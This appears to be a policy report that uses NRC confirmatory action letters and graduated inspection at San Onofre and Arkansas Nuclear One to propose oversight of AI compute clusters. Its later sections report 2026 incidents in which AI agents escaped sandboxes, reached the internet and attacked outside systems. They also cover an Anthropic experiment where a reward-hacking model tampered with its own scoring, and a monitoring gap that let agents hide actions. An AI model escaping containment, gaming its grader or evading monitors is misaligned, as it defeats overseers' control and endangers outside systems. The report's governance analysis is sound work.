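A license can give inspectors the right to enter a cluster, but the regulator still has to get the operator to fix any problems they find. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, sometimes agrees on repairs with a plant's owner and records them in a confirmatory action letter. It used these letters at San Onofre in California, where two reactors stayed shut until their owner decided to retire them, and at Arkansas Nuclear One, where both reactors kept running under heavy inspection.

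### What a confirmatory action letter can do

The NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024), a guide for the agency's staff, classes a confirmatory action letter as an administrative action. The plant's owner must agree to the steps in the letter, though the two sides may negotiate them first. The concern must be serious enough that the staff would probably issue an order if the owner refused. An owner might promise to repair equipment, pay for an independent audit, or investigate why something failed. It can also agree to shut the plant down temporarily and not restart it without the NRC's approval.

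These promises aren't legally binding. The only binding part is a duty to report under the Atomic Energy Act. The owner must tell the NRC if it understands the promises differently from the letter, if it can't meet the schedule, and when it has finished. An owner that misses a deadline therefore breaks the law only if it fails to report the delay.

If an owner breaks a promise, the NRC's mildest response is to send a notice of deviation, recording the failure and asking for an explanation. The NRC can also demand information under oath, by default within 20 days, to decide whether it can still rely on the owner, or issue an order that turns the promises into requirements.

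Staff should use an order from the start if they doubt the owner's integrity or think it may not comply. They should also consider one whenever they need a legally binding requirement. A confirmatory order, like a letter, records steps that the owner has accepted, but it legally requires the owner to carry them out. The British voluntary requirements on Monzo and Starling are closer to a confirmatory order than to a letter. An order also comes with an opportunity for a hearing, which a letter does not.

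San Onofre's owner, Southern California Edison, had dealt with both a confirmatory order and a confirmatory action letter. The order came earlier, followed willful violations, and required 14 actions. The company gave the NRC written closure criteria for each action, and at the time of one progress report the NRC had inspected and closed 12. Closing a letter can be much less formal. NRC staff decide case by case whether to inspect, and may tell the owner orally that it can restart before they send the written closure.

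### San Onofre's worn tubes

San Onofre had two working reactors, Units 2 and 3, each with two steam generators. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of narrow tubes and boils separate water around them. The steam drives a turbine. The tubes also keep the reactor's radioactive water out of the rest of the plant.

Edison replaced the generators, which had run for nearly thirty years, in projects that finished in 2010 and 2011. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes, 377 more than before, and a different tube support structure. An NRC rule lets an owner change its plant without a license amendment if the owner determines that the change passes certain safety tests. Edison concluded that the new generators were a like-for-like replacement and that their different design needed no amendment.

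On January 31, 2012, radiation alarms at Unit 3 revealed a leak of about 82 gallons a day, and the operators shut the reactor down. Unit 2 was already shut for refueling. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order (Resolving Issues Referred by the Commission in CLI-12-20)* (2013) gives the fullest account of what Edison found. More than 150 tubes in each of Unit 3's generators had rubbed against their neighbors. Over 100 in each had lost at least 35% of their wall thickness, the point at which Edison had to plug a tube and stop using it. In Unit 2, only one pair of tubes had worn against each other.

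The damage had developed quickly. According to the NRC's *SONGS Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, the generators had run for the equivalent of about 1.7 years at full power in Unit 2 and one year in Unit 3. Edison blamed fluid elastic instability, in which fast-moving steam gives a tube energy faster than the tube can lose it, so the vibrations grow. Nobody had previously seen this instability make tubes in such a generator hit each other.

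Edison sent the NRC a plan on March 23, and NRC staff confirmed their understanding of it by telephone on March 26. The NRC issued its *Confirmatory Action Letter* (2012) the next day. Edison had agreed to investigate the wear, correct it, and wait for the NRC's permission to restart. Unit 2 could not enter startup until the NRC finished its review. Unit 3, the more damaged reactor, could not enter even hot shutdown, an earlier stage.

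In public, the letter looked like an order. ABC7's *NRC orders San Onofre nuclear units to remain shut down* quoted the NRC's regional administrator, Elmo Collins, as saying that "the plant will not be permitted to restart" until the agency was satisfied. The NRC later cited the letter when it told Edison that the company was "required" to submit its answers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *San Onofre Unit 2 Steam Generator Root Cause Report* (2012), an October letter from the advocacy group to Collins, commended NRC staff for issuing the confirmatory action letter.

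Edison kept its promise not to restart, but this is weak evidence about whether companies generally obey such letters. A large reactor cannot feed power into the grid without people noticing, and the NRC could have answered an unauthorized restart with an immediate order, so Edison had almost nothing to gain by trying. However, a cluster operator that promised to stop a large training run could resume it while its chips appeared from outside to be doing permitted work.

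### A plan to restart at 70% power

On October 3, 2012, Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at no more than 70% of full power. It had already plugged about 3% of the tubes, including many that had not yet worn badly. It would run the reactor for at most 150 days, not counting time below 15% power, and then shut it down and inspect the tubes again.

Edison reasoned that lower power would make the steam wetter. Liquid around a tube absorbs more of its vibration than gas does, so the tubes would be less likely to become unstable. Edison calculated that at 70% power the steam would be about as wet as in other plants that had not had this problem. Even if the calculation was wrong, Edison expected the inspection to come before any tube wore through.

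The NRC's staff sent Edison more than 70 requests for further information. In one, they pointed out that the plant's license required the tubes to stay sound across the full range of normal operation, which for Unit 2 went up to 100% power. Edison submitted an analysis meant to show that the tubes would hold at full power, but could guarantee them for only another eleven months. In April 2013 it also asked for a temporary license amendment limiting the reactor to 70% power.

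By then, the environmental group Friends of the Earth had asked for a public hearing. Federal law lets people whose interests are affected request one when the NRC amends a license. The group argued that the letter and the process for resolving the issues in it amounted to a license amendment. The five commissioners who head the NRC sent that question to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three administrative judges independent of the agency's staff.

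### The ruling of May 2013

The board agreed with Friends of the Earth on May 13, 2013. It accepted that the four-page letter did not by itself change the license, but found that the letter had begun a process that would end, if Edison succeeded, with a reactor running on terms the license did not allow. The board gave three reasons and considered each sufficient on its own.

The easiest reason to follow, which the staff had found, was that Unit 2's tubes had to be safe up to full power, while Edison was proposing to run the unit on the grounds that they were safe up to 70%. The board also pointed out that the safety analysis behind the license assumed the design ruled out such vibration. Vibration in Unit 3 had disproved that assumption for the new generators, and Unit 2's generators had the same design.

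The board's remaining reason was that it considered the plan a test that departed from the methods in the plant's safety analysis. The NRC's rules require an amendment for such a test. Edison had a theory that 70% power would prevent the wear, and the proposed months of operation would show whether the theory was right. Edison replied that a large change in an analysis doesn't automatically require an amendment, since the rule covers changes to a method of evaluation but not to the numbers put into it.

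At the oral argument, the NRC staff's own lawyer accepted that lowering the maximum power in a license would require an amendment, just as raising it would. But not every restriction changes a license. In 1985 a federal appeals court found that the NRC needed no amendment to let Three Mile Island restart under agreed restrictions, because the owner could comply with both the restrictions and the existing license. In Edison's case, the board thought the company could not comply with both.

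### Whether a letter may carry so much

Edison argued that the board should have looked only at the letter. It warned that owners might refuse to sign such letters if signing could lead to a public hearing, and that the NRC would then lose a quick, flexible way to settle safety problems. The staff agreed with this narrow reading and said they would handle any amendment separately.

The staff's stronger objection was to the timing. In a motion to the commissioners, the NRC staff (2013) complained that the board had judged "future hypothetical" actions. Earlier cases had examined what the NRC had already done, and the Seabrook case had looked only at the confirmatory action letter. At San Onofre, the staff had approved nothing and might have rejected the plan.

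Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Answer* (2013) defended the ruling as a limit on enforcement powers. The groups argued that if an owner wants to operate outside its license, the NRC has to conduct a licensing review, in which the public can request a hearing, and cannot use an enforcement letter instead. They considered the right to request a hearing part of how the NRC keeps plants safe, because it lets outsiders challenge a proposed change.

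The critics' argument about substance seems stronger to me, because an agency could otherwise avoid any hearing by calling its decision something else.

All the parties, including the staff, had asked the board to rule without waiting for a final decision, which also weakens the objection about timing. If the board had waited, the staff could have allowed the restart orally, and the reactor might already have been running when a hearing began.

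Edison's warning has some merit, because a letter that leads to months of litigation is no longer quick. But an owner that refuses to sign can expect an order, which carries a right to a hearing for the people it harms. The board thought the case too unusual to influence other owners. It also quoted the 2010 edition of the manual, which recommended letters for "short-term actions" before an order. The San Onofre letter stayed open for 16 months, and no order replaced it.

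### How the case ended

On June 7, 2013, the last day to appeal the ruling, Edison told the NRC that it would not restart either reactor. The announcement came 25 days after the ruling, but the timing alone does not prove that the ruling caused the decision. Both reactors had been idle for more than 16 months. Unit 3 was in much worse condition than Unit 2, and Edison did not expect the NRC to close the letter for Unit 3 for several years.

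The staff had planned to appeal the ruling but instead asked the commissioners to vacate it, which would cancel its legal effect. The commissioners agreed in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013). They said they routinely vacate a board's decision when a case ends before they can review it, and they took no position on whether the board had been right. The ruling would not have bound later boards anyway, though lawyers in a dispute over another plant, Davis-Besse, had already cited it.

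The question therefore remains open, but the NRC's guidance now supports the staff's position. Under the current manual, neither a confirmatory action letter nor the steps needed to close one count as license amendments, and the staff must handle any amendment separately. The passage on closing letters that the board quoted from the 2010 edition did not include this rule. A manual cannot settle what a federal law requires, so another group could make the same argument about another plant.

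A law on compute clusters could specify in advance that a regulator may use a letter to freeze activity or tighten a limit for a fixed period, such as 90 days. Any lasting change to what the operator may do would require a published license amendment. In 90 days, the example cluster of 20,000 chips could perform about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so from its first day the letter would have to cover the work that worried the regulator.

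If the monitoring equipment on the example cluster proved unreliable, the operator could offer something similar to the 70% plan and run only 14,000 of its chips. A 10^25 FLOP run would then take about 21 days instead of 14.5, and a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 207 days instead of 145. Lower power might have removed the cause of the wear at San Onofre, but using fewer chips would only delay a large run. The regulator would do better to ask for a cap on the compute used in each run until the monitoring worked.

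### Graduated inspection

The NRC also varies how closely it inspects a plant, using a system it described in a revision of its Enforcement Policy (NRC, 2000). It assigns each inspection finding a color according to its risk: green for very low significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. The agency then uses a chart called the Action Matrix to determine its response. One purpose was to make that response more predictable, so that plants with similar problems would get similar treatment.

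The matrix has five columns, and a plant moves to the right as its findings get worse or more numerous.

| Column | The NRC's response |
|---|---|
| 1 | Normal inspections, which every plant receives |
| 2 | An added inspection of how the owner dealt with the problem (procedure 95001) |
| 3 | A broader inspection that independently checks how far the problem extends (95002) |
| 4 | A team inspection of the plant's management, equipment and safety culture (95003) |
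| 5 | The plant may not operate |

This is a more detailed version of the middle of Braithwaite's pyramid. Most of the steps add scrutiny without limiting output, so a plant can spend years in the fourth column while selling as much electricity as before. The owner still has a strong reason to get the plant out of that column, because it pays for the inspectors' time and the repairs, and a plant in the next column must shut down.

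### Arkansas Nuclear One

Arkansas Nuclear One, near Russellville, has two reactors and belongs to the power company Entergy. On March 31, 2013, workers were moving a generator part weighing more than 500 tons when the temporary crane carrying it collapsed. The accident killed one worker and injured eight. Unit 1, which was shut for refueling, lost its outside power supply, and Unit 2 shut down automatically.

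In 2014 the NRC gave each reactor a yellow finding for the accident. Inspectors then found gaps in the seals and barriers meant to keep floodwater away from safety equipment, which led to another yellow finding for each reactor in January 2015. In March 2015 the NRC moved both reactors to the fourth column, the most heavily inspected category for plants that may still operate.

Almost two years had passed since the accident. Some of that delay was reasonable, because the NRC has to investigate, estimate the risk and let the owner dispute the result before it assigns the finding a color. But the example cluster could complete four runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. A regulator of clusters would need the power to increase inspections after a preliminary finding and reduce them if the finding proved wrong.

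The 95003 inspection took place in early 2016. This type of inspection is meant to help the NRC decide whether a plant can keep operating and what else might stop its decline. Inspectors ask why the owner failed to prevent or catch the faults that brought the plant into the fourth column. They examine the corrective action program, the owner's system for recording and fixing problems. They also interview employees about whether they feel free to report concerns, and independently assess the plant's safety culture.

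The NRC issued the confirmatory action letter in June 2016, after the inspection. The letter recorded actions from Entergy's own recovery plan, so Entergy had proposed much of what it then had to do. Inspectors returned repeatedly to check groups of actions. In June 2018 the NRC closed the letter and moved both reactors back to the first column, after about three years and three months in the fourth.

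The two letters therefore served different purposes. The San Onofre letter came within two months of the leak, before anyone fully understood the cause, and stopped the reactors from running. The Arkansas Nuclear One letter came after a long diagnosis and set out a program of repairs at reactors that were still running. The second purpose is easier to achieve with a nonbinding letter, because if Entergy had missed a deadline, inspectors who were already visiting regularly could have noticed, and the NRC could have kept the reactors in the fourth column.

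### Whether added inspection improves a plant

The return of Arkansas Nuclear One to normal oversight is weak evidence that the added inspections made the plant safer. The NRC's decision depended largely on whether Entergy had completed its list of actions, which it could complete without making an accident less likely. Entergy also had its own reasons to improve after a fatal accident, and might have done much of the same work without the added inspections.

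A plant can also appear to improve by chance. Suppose each of 100 identical reactors has a 3% chance every year of a serious finding through bad luck alone. About three will have one in any year, and each of those three will have a 97% chance of a clean record the next year, whatever the inspectors do. Luck is a less convincing explanation for Arkansas Nuclear One, where two unrelated faults, a failed crane and leaky flood barriers, both went uncorrected. Still, the NRC gives the added inspection to every plant in the fourth column, so there is no similar group without it for comparison.

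San Onofre offers more direct evidence, although it comes from a document review rather than an inspection team. The staff's questions showed that the 70% plan conflicted with the license, and Edison then applied for an amendment. Without those questions, the plan might have gone ahead despite the conflict.

But the NRC had also inspected both of San Onofre's replacement projects in 2010 and 2011, and the generators still went into service with a flawed design. An NRC team later concluded that the design did not provide enough margin to prevent the vibration. Inspectors are better at checking whether a company has followed its plan than at noticing that the plan rests on a false assumption. A cluster inspector could likewise confirm that an operator had installed every monitor it promised without discovering that the monitors miss a new training method.

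### Inspectors at a cluster

The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant, each working full time at a single site. A resident at a cluster could start each day with a list of the largest jobs. At most 20 jobs could each use 1,000 or more of the example cluster's chips at once, which is few enough for one person to follow. A 1,000-chip job would take about 290 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, giving the resident plenty of time to ask about it, but a job using the whole cluster would take only two weeks.

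The resident would need to see the scheduling records, which show which jobs ran on which chips, and compare them with meters that the operator does not control. Access to the staff may be just as valuable. A few conversations in the first week could have revealed that Starling's engineers did not know about its ban. The resident should be able to speak to engineers without a manager present. (Anthropic and OpenAI have recently promised to host outside evaluators, a related arrangement that so far rests on the companies' consent.)

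A resident inspector who spends years with the same people may become reluctant to report them, so the regulator should move residents between sites and send visiting teams to check their work. The regulator would also have to bar residents from working for the operator or its competitors for some time afterwards, since they would know a lot about unreleased models.

The NRC and the plants both rely on complete and accurate records to monitor safety, so a draft of the NRC's Enforcement Policy (2012) treats even accidental reporting failures as important. The 2000 policy graded false performance data by what the error concealed. An error that did not change a plant's color rating was minor, while one that made a yellow or red plant look green was much more serious. The NRC also chose not to punish honest errors in the first months, when everyone was still learning the system.

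A regulator of clusters could copy both ideas. If an operator reported 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that used 6.3 × 10^24, the error would not matter under a cap of 10^25. If it reported 9.9 × 10^24 for a run that used 1.01 × 10^25, the error would be about the same size but would hide a violation.

### Promises that an inspector can close

A confirmatory action letter for an AI cluster should include written criteria for closing the letter, as San Onofre's earlier confirmatory order did. Without them, an operator can claim too early that it has done enough, or a cautious regulator can keep adding demands.

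| Vague promise | Version with a closure criterion |
|---|---|
| Improve oversight of large runs | A named manager approves every run above 10^24 FLOP in writing, and inspectors find no unapproved run in 90 days of records |
| Repair the monitoring system | The system detects at least 19 of 20 training jobs that inspectors start without warning |
| Train staff on the cap | Inspectors interview 15 engineers of their own choosing, and all can state the cap and whom to ask about it |
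| Check customers more carefully | The operator identifies the ultimate owner of every tenant with 200 or more chips, and inspectors confirm a random sample |

These numbers are examples that a regulator would have to adjust to the case. The second and third rows test whether a change worked, while a criterion such as "install new software" or "hold a training course" would test only whether the operator had acted. Some criteria also take time to confirm. A monitoring system that works on the day of the inspection may fail a month later, so the regulator might close the promise provisionally and repeat the test before closing the whole letter.

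Since a letter's promises aren't binding, the regulator should choose between a letter and an order partly by how easily it could detect a broken promise. A letter is enough for a promise to admit inspectors, because they would know at once if the operator refused. A promise not to exceed a training-run cap is much easier to break in secret, and breaking it could be worth a great deal of money, so the cap belongs in an order.

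### Software that changes during the inspection

Replacing Unit 2's steam generators took about seven months, and everyone at the plant knew it was happening. A cluster operator can change its scheduling software in minutes and reassign thousands of chips the same afternoon, so an inspector's report could be out of date before the regulator published it. At Arkansas Nuclear One, several months passed between the main inspection and the letter, but that delay matters less at a nuclear plant because its equipment takes longer to change.

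The NRC's procedures would need much shorter deadlines for AI clusters. The usual 20 days for answering a demand for information would give the example cluster time to finish a 10^25 FLOP run and begin another. Edison's proposed 150 days between tube inspections would be long enough for a 10^26 FLOP run. A cluster operator should have to answer questions about a current run within a day or two, and pause the run if it can't.

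The letters' notice requirement would transfer well to AI clusters. A plant's owner must notify the NRC in writing before it changes or departs from anything it has promised. A letter for a cluster could require the same notice before the operator altered the monitoring software, connected more chips, or changed how it separated training from inference. The letter should exempt routine security updates, or inspectors would receive hundreds of notices and the operator would have a reason to delay urgent repairs.

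The operator should not be the only judge of which changes are routine. Edison decided for itself that its new steam generators were similar enough to the old ones to count as routine, and the error, if it was one, was discovered only after a leak. Changes to a monitoring system's software are easier to check, because inspectors can easily repeat their test training jobs after each change. If the system missed a test job, the operator could return to the previous version the same day, which Edison could not do with its generators.

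## The partial pauses OpenAI and Anthropic placed on their own work in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, each paused some of their own training and testing and continued the rest. No regulator ordered them to. The main pauses followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) reached the internet or broke into outside systems without permission.

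These pauses are the closest examples so far of partial operating restrictions at leading AI companies. They are good evidence of what such a company can switch off and how quickly, but much weaker evidence of whether it would obey a restriction it did not want, because each company chose its own limits and decided when to lift them.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training that uses a model's graded attempts at tasks. An RL environment is a practice task together with its tools and grader. Some environments let the model write and run code, so a model that finds a gap in the surrounding security can act on other computers.

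OpenAI first restricted inference. According to its August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), immediately after the July incident the company stopped running its leading models in research clusters on jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more secure way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume.

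It also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During that time it strengthened the isolation of its research systems, extended its monitoring, and did more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products were continuing when Fortune (2026) reported the pause.

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run for longer, saying in August that it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A training-run cap would instead have stopped the large run and allowed the small ones.

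The two posts also describe the large run differently. The first calls it "planned" and "on hold", while the second says OpenAI "restarted" it. OpenAI either interrupted a run that had already begun or only delayed its start, and a delay is much harder for an outsider to check.

OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to work on Astra, a model it thought might be able to attack well-protected systems with little human help. Many Astra jobs stayed paused until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Neither post names the person or committee that decided on the pauses, or mentions an outside check that the work had stopped.

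The August post is more specific about future emergencies. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A regulator could usefully copy this rule, because it makes pausing the default when staff are uncertain and so avoids a long debate.

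OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, although the amount varies. At that rate, a developer using 10,000 chips for monitored inference would need roughly 2,000 more for the monitoring.

OpenAI also delayed Astra's release. A White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Delaying a release protects people from what users might do with the model, but it does not stop the model from running code inside the company. The July incident happened during an internal test. A regulator worried about internal incidents has to restrict work at the facility, even before customers can use the model.

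### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic restricted testing as well as training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) says the company paused outside organizations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models. The evaluations measure how well a model can hack, and Anthropic had turned off some of the models' safeguards for these tests. It also briefly paused its own cyber evaluations.

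Before resuming its own tests, Anthropic built software to detect when a model tried to escape the test environment. The software blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers had to accept new rules, such as confirming before every evaluation that the test environment was sealed.

A developer learns less about a model while testing is paused. OpenAI reduced a similar problem by moving its safety and alignment work to the new secure systems first. An order that stopped all work on a suspect model would need an exception for tests that could show whether work could safely resume.

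Anthropic also paused higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. Most RL had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments still needed human review and others needed updated detection software. Anthropic could therefore reopen each environment once its own problem was fixed.

In April, before these incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to the RL environments it used for production models. Its developers had been creating environments faster than the company could check them. The freeze lasted about a month and, like BaFin's limit on N26, gave the people responsible for controls time to catch up. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments and returned each of those to use only after fixing it.

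A separate security drive that month had a similar design. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. The security team directed the effort, one of the few for which either company said who was in charge.

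An experiment by Anthropic supports its decision to restrict particular environments. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments in which it could earn a high score by cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems, and was willing to tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much.

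The experiment involved one model and simulated targets, and Anthropic does not claim that cheating during training explains every incident. Still, the experiment raises a problem for a cap measured in FLOP, because a developer could use the same 80 environments in a run far below the cap. An inspector could not tell from chip counts or power readings which environments the developer had used, and would have to see the list of environments and the results of the developer's checks on them.

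### The September pause

OpenAI's third pause was the broadest. After an agent got past its internet restrictions on September 20, the company stopped the affected training run and then paused all other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The paused work could resume once OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, but the company said it would not resume training the model involved.

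The wording left the scope unclear because "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference. If it applied to all three, OpenAI could have continued pre-training, which does not normally require a model to use tools. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026), a Brazilian report, noted that the company had not explained the pause's exact scope, its expected length, or which other models it covered. If a license were worded this way, the operator would have a strong incentive to choose the less restrictive reading.

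OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference" on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement does not mention pre-training, so it does not settle which reading was correct. OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, which would mean it began on September 20, the day of the incident. The company made the wider decision afterwards, so most of the work probably stopped for less than 11 days.

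Before resuming the paused work, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, some of which let them escape isolation and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

These results cast doubt on the August pause, which OpenAI had also used to tighten network isolation and test its defenses. Another model got online 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, although the company's safety case had assumed this was impossible. The conditions for resuming in August were evidently too easy to meet. A regulator that makes red-teaming a condition should specify what testers must attempt and what result counts as a pass. Otherwise, a company can run a weak test and truthfully report that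 it has done the red-teaming.

Sydney von Arx, founder of the AI safety organization Nightingale, asked in Exame whether OpenAI would patch the problem and resume as fast as possible, or find and fix the root cause. The October results are mildly encouraging because the company looked beyond the original gap and repaired other weaknesses. But OpenAI reported these results itself, and a few weeks without another announced incident would not show that it had found the root cause.

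### The case for self-restraint

OpenAI argues that as models become more capable, developing and testing them internally also becomes riskier, so its safeguards have to stay ahead. OpenAI limited risky jobs immediately after the July incident, and that speed is a strong point in favor of self-restraint. By comparison, the NRC took almost two months to send San Onofre its letter and almost two years to step up inspections at Arkansas Nuclear One.

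The companies also knew which jobs were dangerous. A regulator without access to their systems could hardly have separated jobs that executed code from those that did not, or chosen which RL environments to keep closed. It would probably have had to stop much more work to be equally safe.

OpenAI says the pauses caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not publish an amount, so outsiders cannot compare the cost with the value of the delayed runs.

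The main weakness is that a company can change its mind. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February 2026, Axios reported. OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), but nobody outside the company can require it to do so.

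Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's decision to take more time, but asked whether the public could trust AI companies to weigh the risks properly with "a competitor breathing down their neck" (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026). Marcus (2026) argues in *Pause OpenAI, now* that OpenAI lacks the judgment to be a good steward of the technology.

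The companies accept part of this criticism. Anthropic distinguishes one company's slowdown from an industry-wide one, which it says governments and companies should coordinate and outsiders should be able to verify. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has called for voluntary slowdowns, but also for mandatory safety rules that outside auditors or governments would enforce, according to Business Today's *OpenAI may hit the brakes on AI development, Sam Altman tells staff*.

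A joint slowdown would reduce each company's fear of losing customers to the other participants, but not to competitors who stay out, including Chinese ones. President Trump cited that competition as a reason not to intervene, saying the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". For now, the companies have to decide for themselves how much delay they can accept.

### Telling a pause from a schedule change

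Training schedules change for ordinary reasons such as faulty hardware, software bugs or a shortage of chips. If a company says it delayed a run for safety, an outsider usually cannot tell whether the run would have started on time anyway.

Companies have commercial reasons to describe a delay this way. Fortune (2026) observed in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing over which was more attuned to safety. A pause can reassure investors and regulators, and the company gives up little if it was not ready to proceed.

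A shortage of chips could have a similar effect. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so that existing subscribers would have enough capacity. Nothing suggests that OpenAI paused training to free chips for its customers, but the company's posts alone are not enough to rule that out.

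The timing of the announcements makes checking harder.

| Paused work | Pause announced | Work resumed | Resumption announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: RL on models intended for deployment | August 18 | After two weeks, apparently before August 18 | August 18 |
| OpenAI: largest planned RL run | August 18 | August 28 | September 1 |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations | August 31 | By August 31 | August 31 |
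| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | August 31 | Most by August 31 | August 31, with some still paused |
| OpenAI: most capable models | September 25 | October 1 | October 23 |

An inspector relying on OpenAI's public posts would have learned of the two-week pause too late to check it, but would have had ten days to check the delay to the largest run and six days to check the September pause. OpenAI then waited 22 days to announce that work had resumed. In that time, the example cluster could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP and half of another.

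A few days before OpenAI's August announcement, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it need not slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet its own pause on higher-risk environments was probably in force at the time, since it had followed the July incidents and lasted several weeks. Anthropic may have thought such a limited pause did not amount to slowing down, but the public could not tell from the company's statements what it had stopped.

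Some independent evidence supports part of OpenAI's account of the September pause. One of the flaws OpenAI found was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Brotli's developers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). This supports OpenAI's claim that it tested its defenses seriously, but it does not establish that training stopped during the tests, since a company could test and train at the same time.

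METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Anthropic planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents, not of whether it kept to its pauses.

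Anthropic's account shows why such checks matter even when a company acts in good faith. Its monitoring software flagged some flawed RL environments, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not found misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

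Outsiders may get better access. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded outside evaluators, and the voluntary White House accord signed that month provides for an external auditor. How well either could check a pause depends on what they are allowed to see. An evaluator who only tests finished models would learn almost nothing about whether a training run had stopped.

To check a pause on a training run already under way, an evaluator could record the latest saved model's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. When the pause ended, the evaluator would confirm that training resumed from the same file. The company could still have trained a copy during the pause, so the evaluator would also need scheduling records for all the chips capable of continuing the run.

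A training run that has not started has produced no saved model to fingerprint. The evaluator would need the company's training schedule from before the pause, and evidence that the chips, data and software were ready on the planned date. If they were not ready, the run may not have been able to start then even without the pause.
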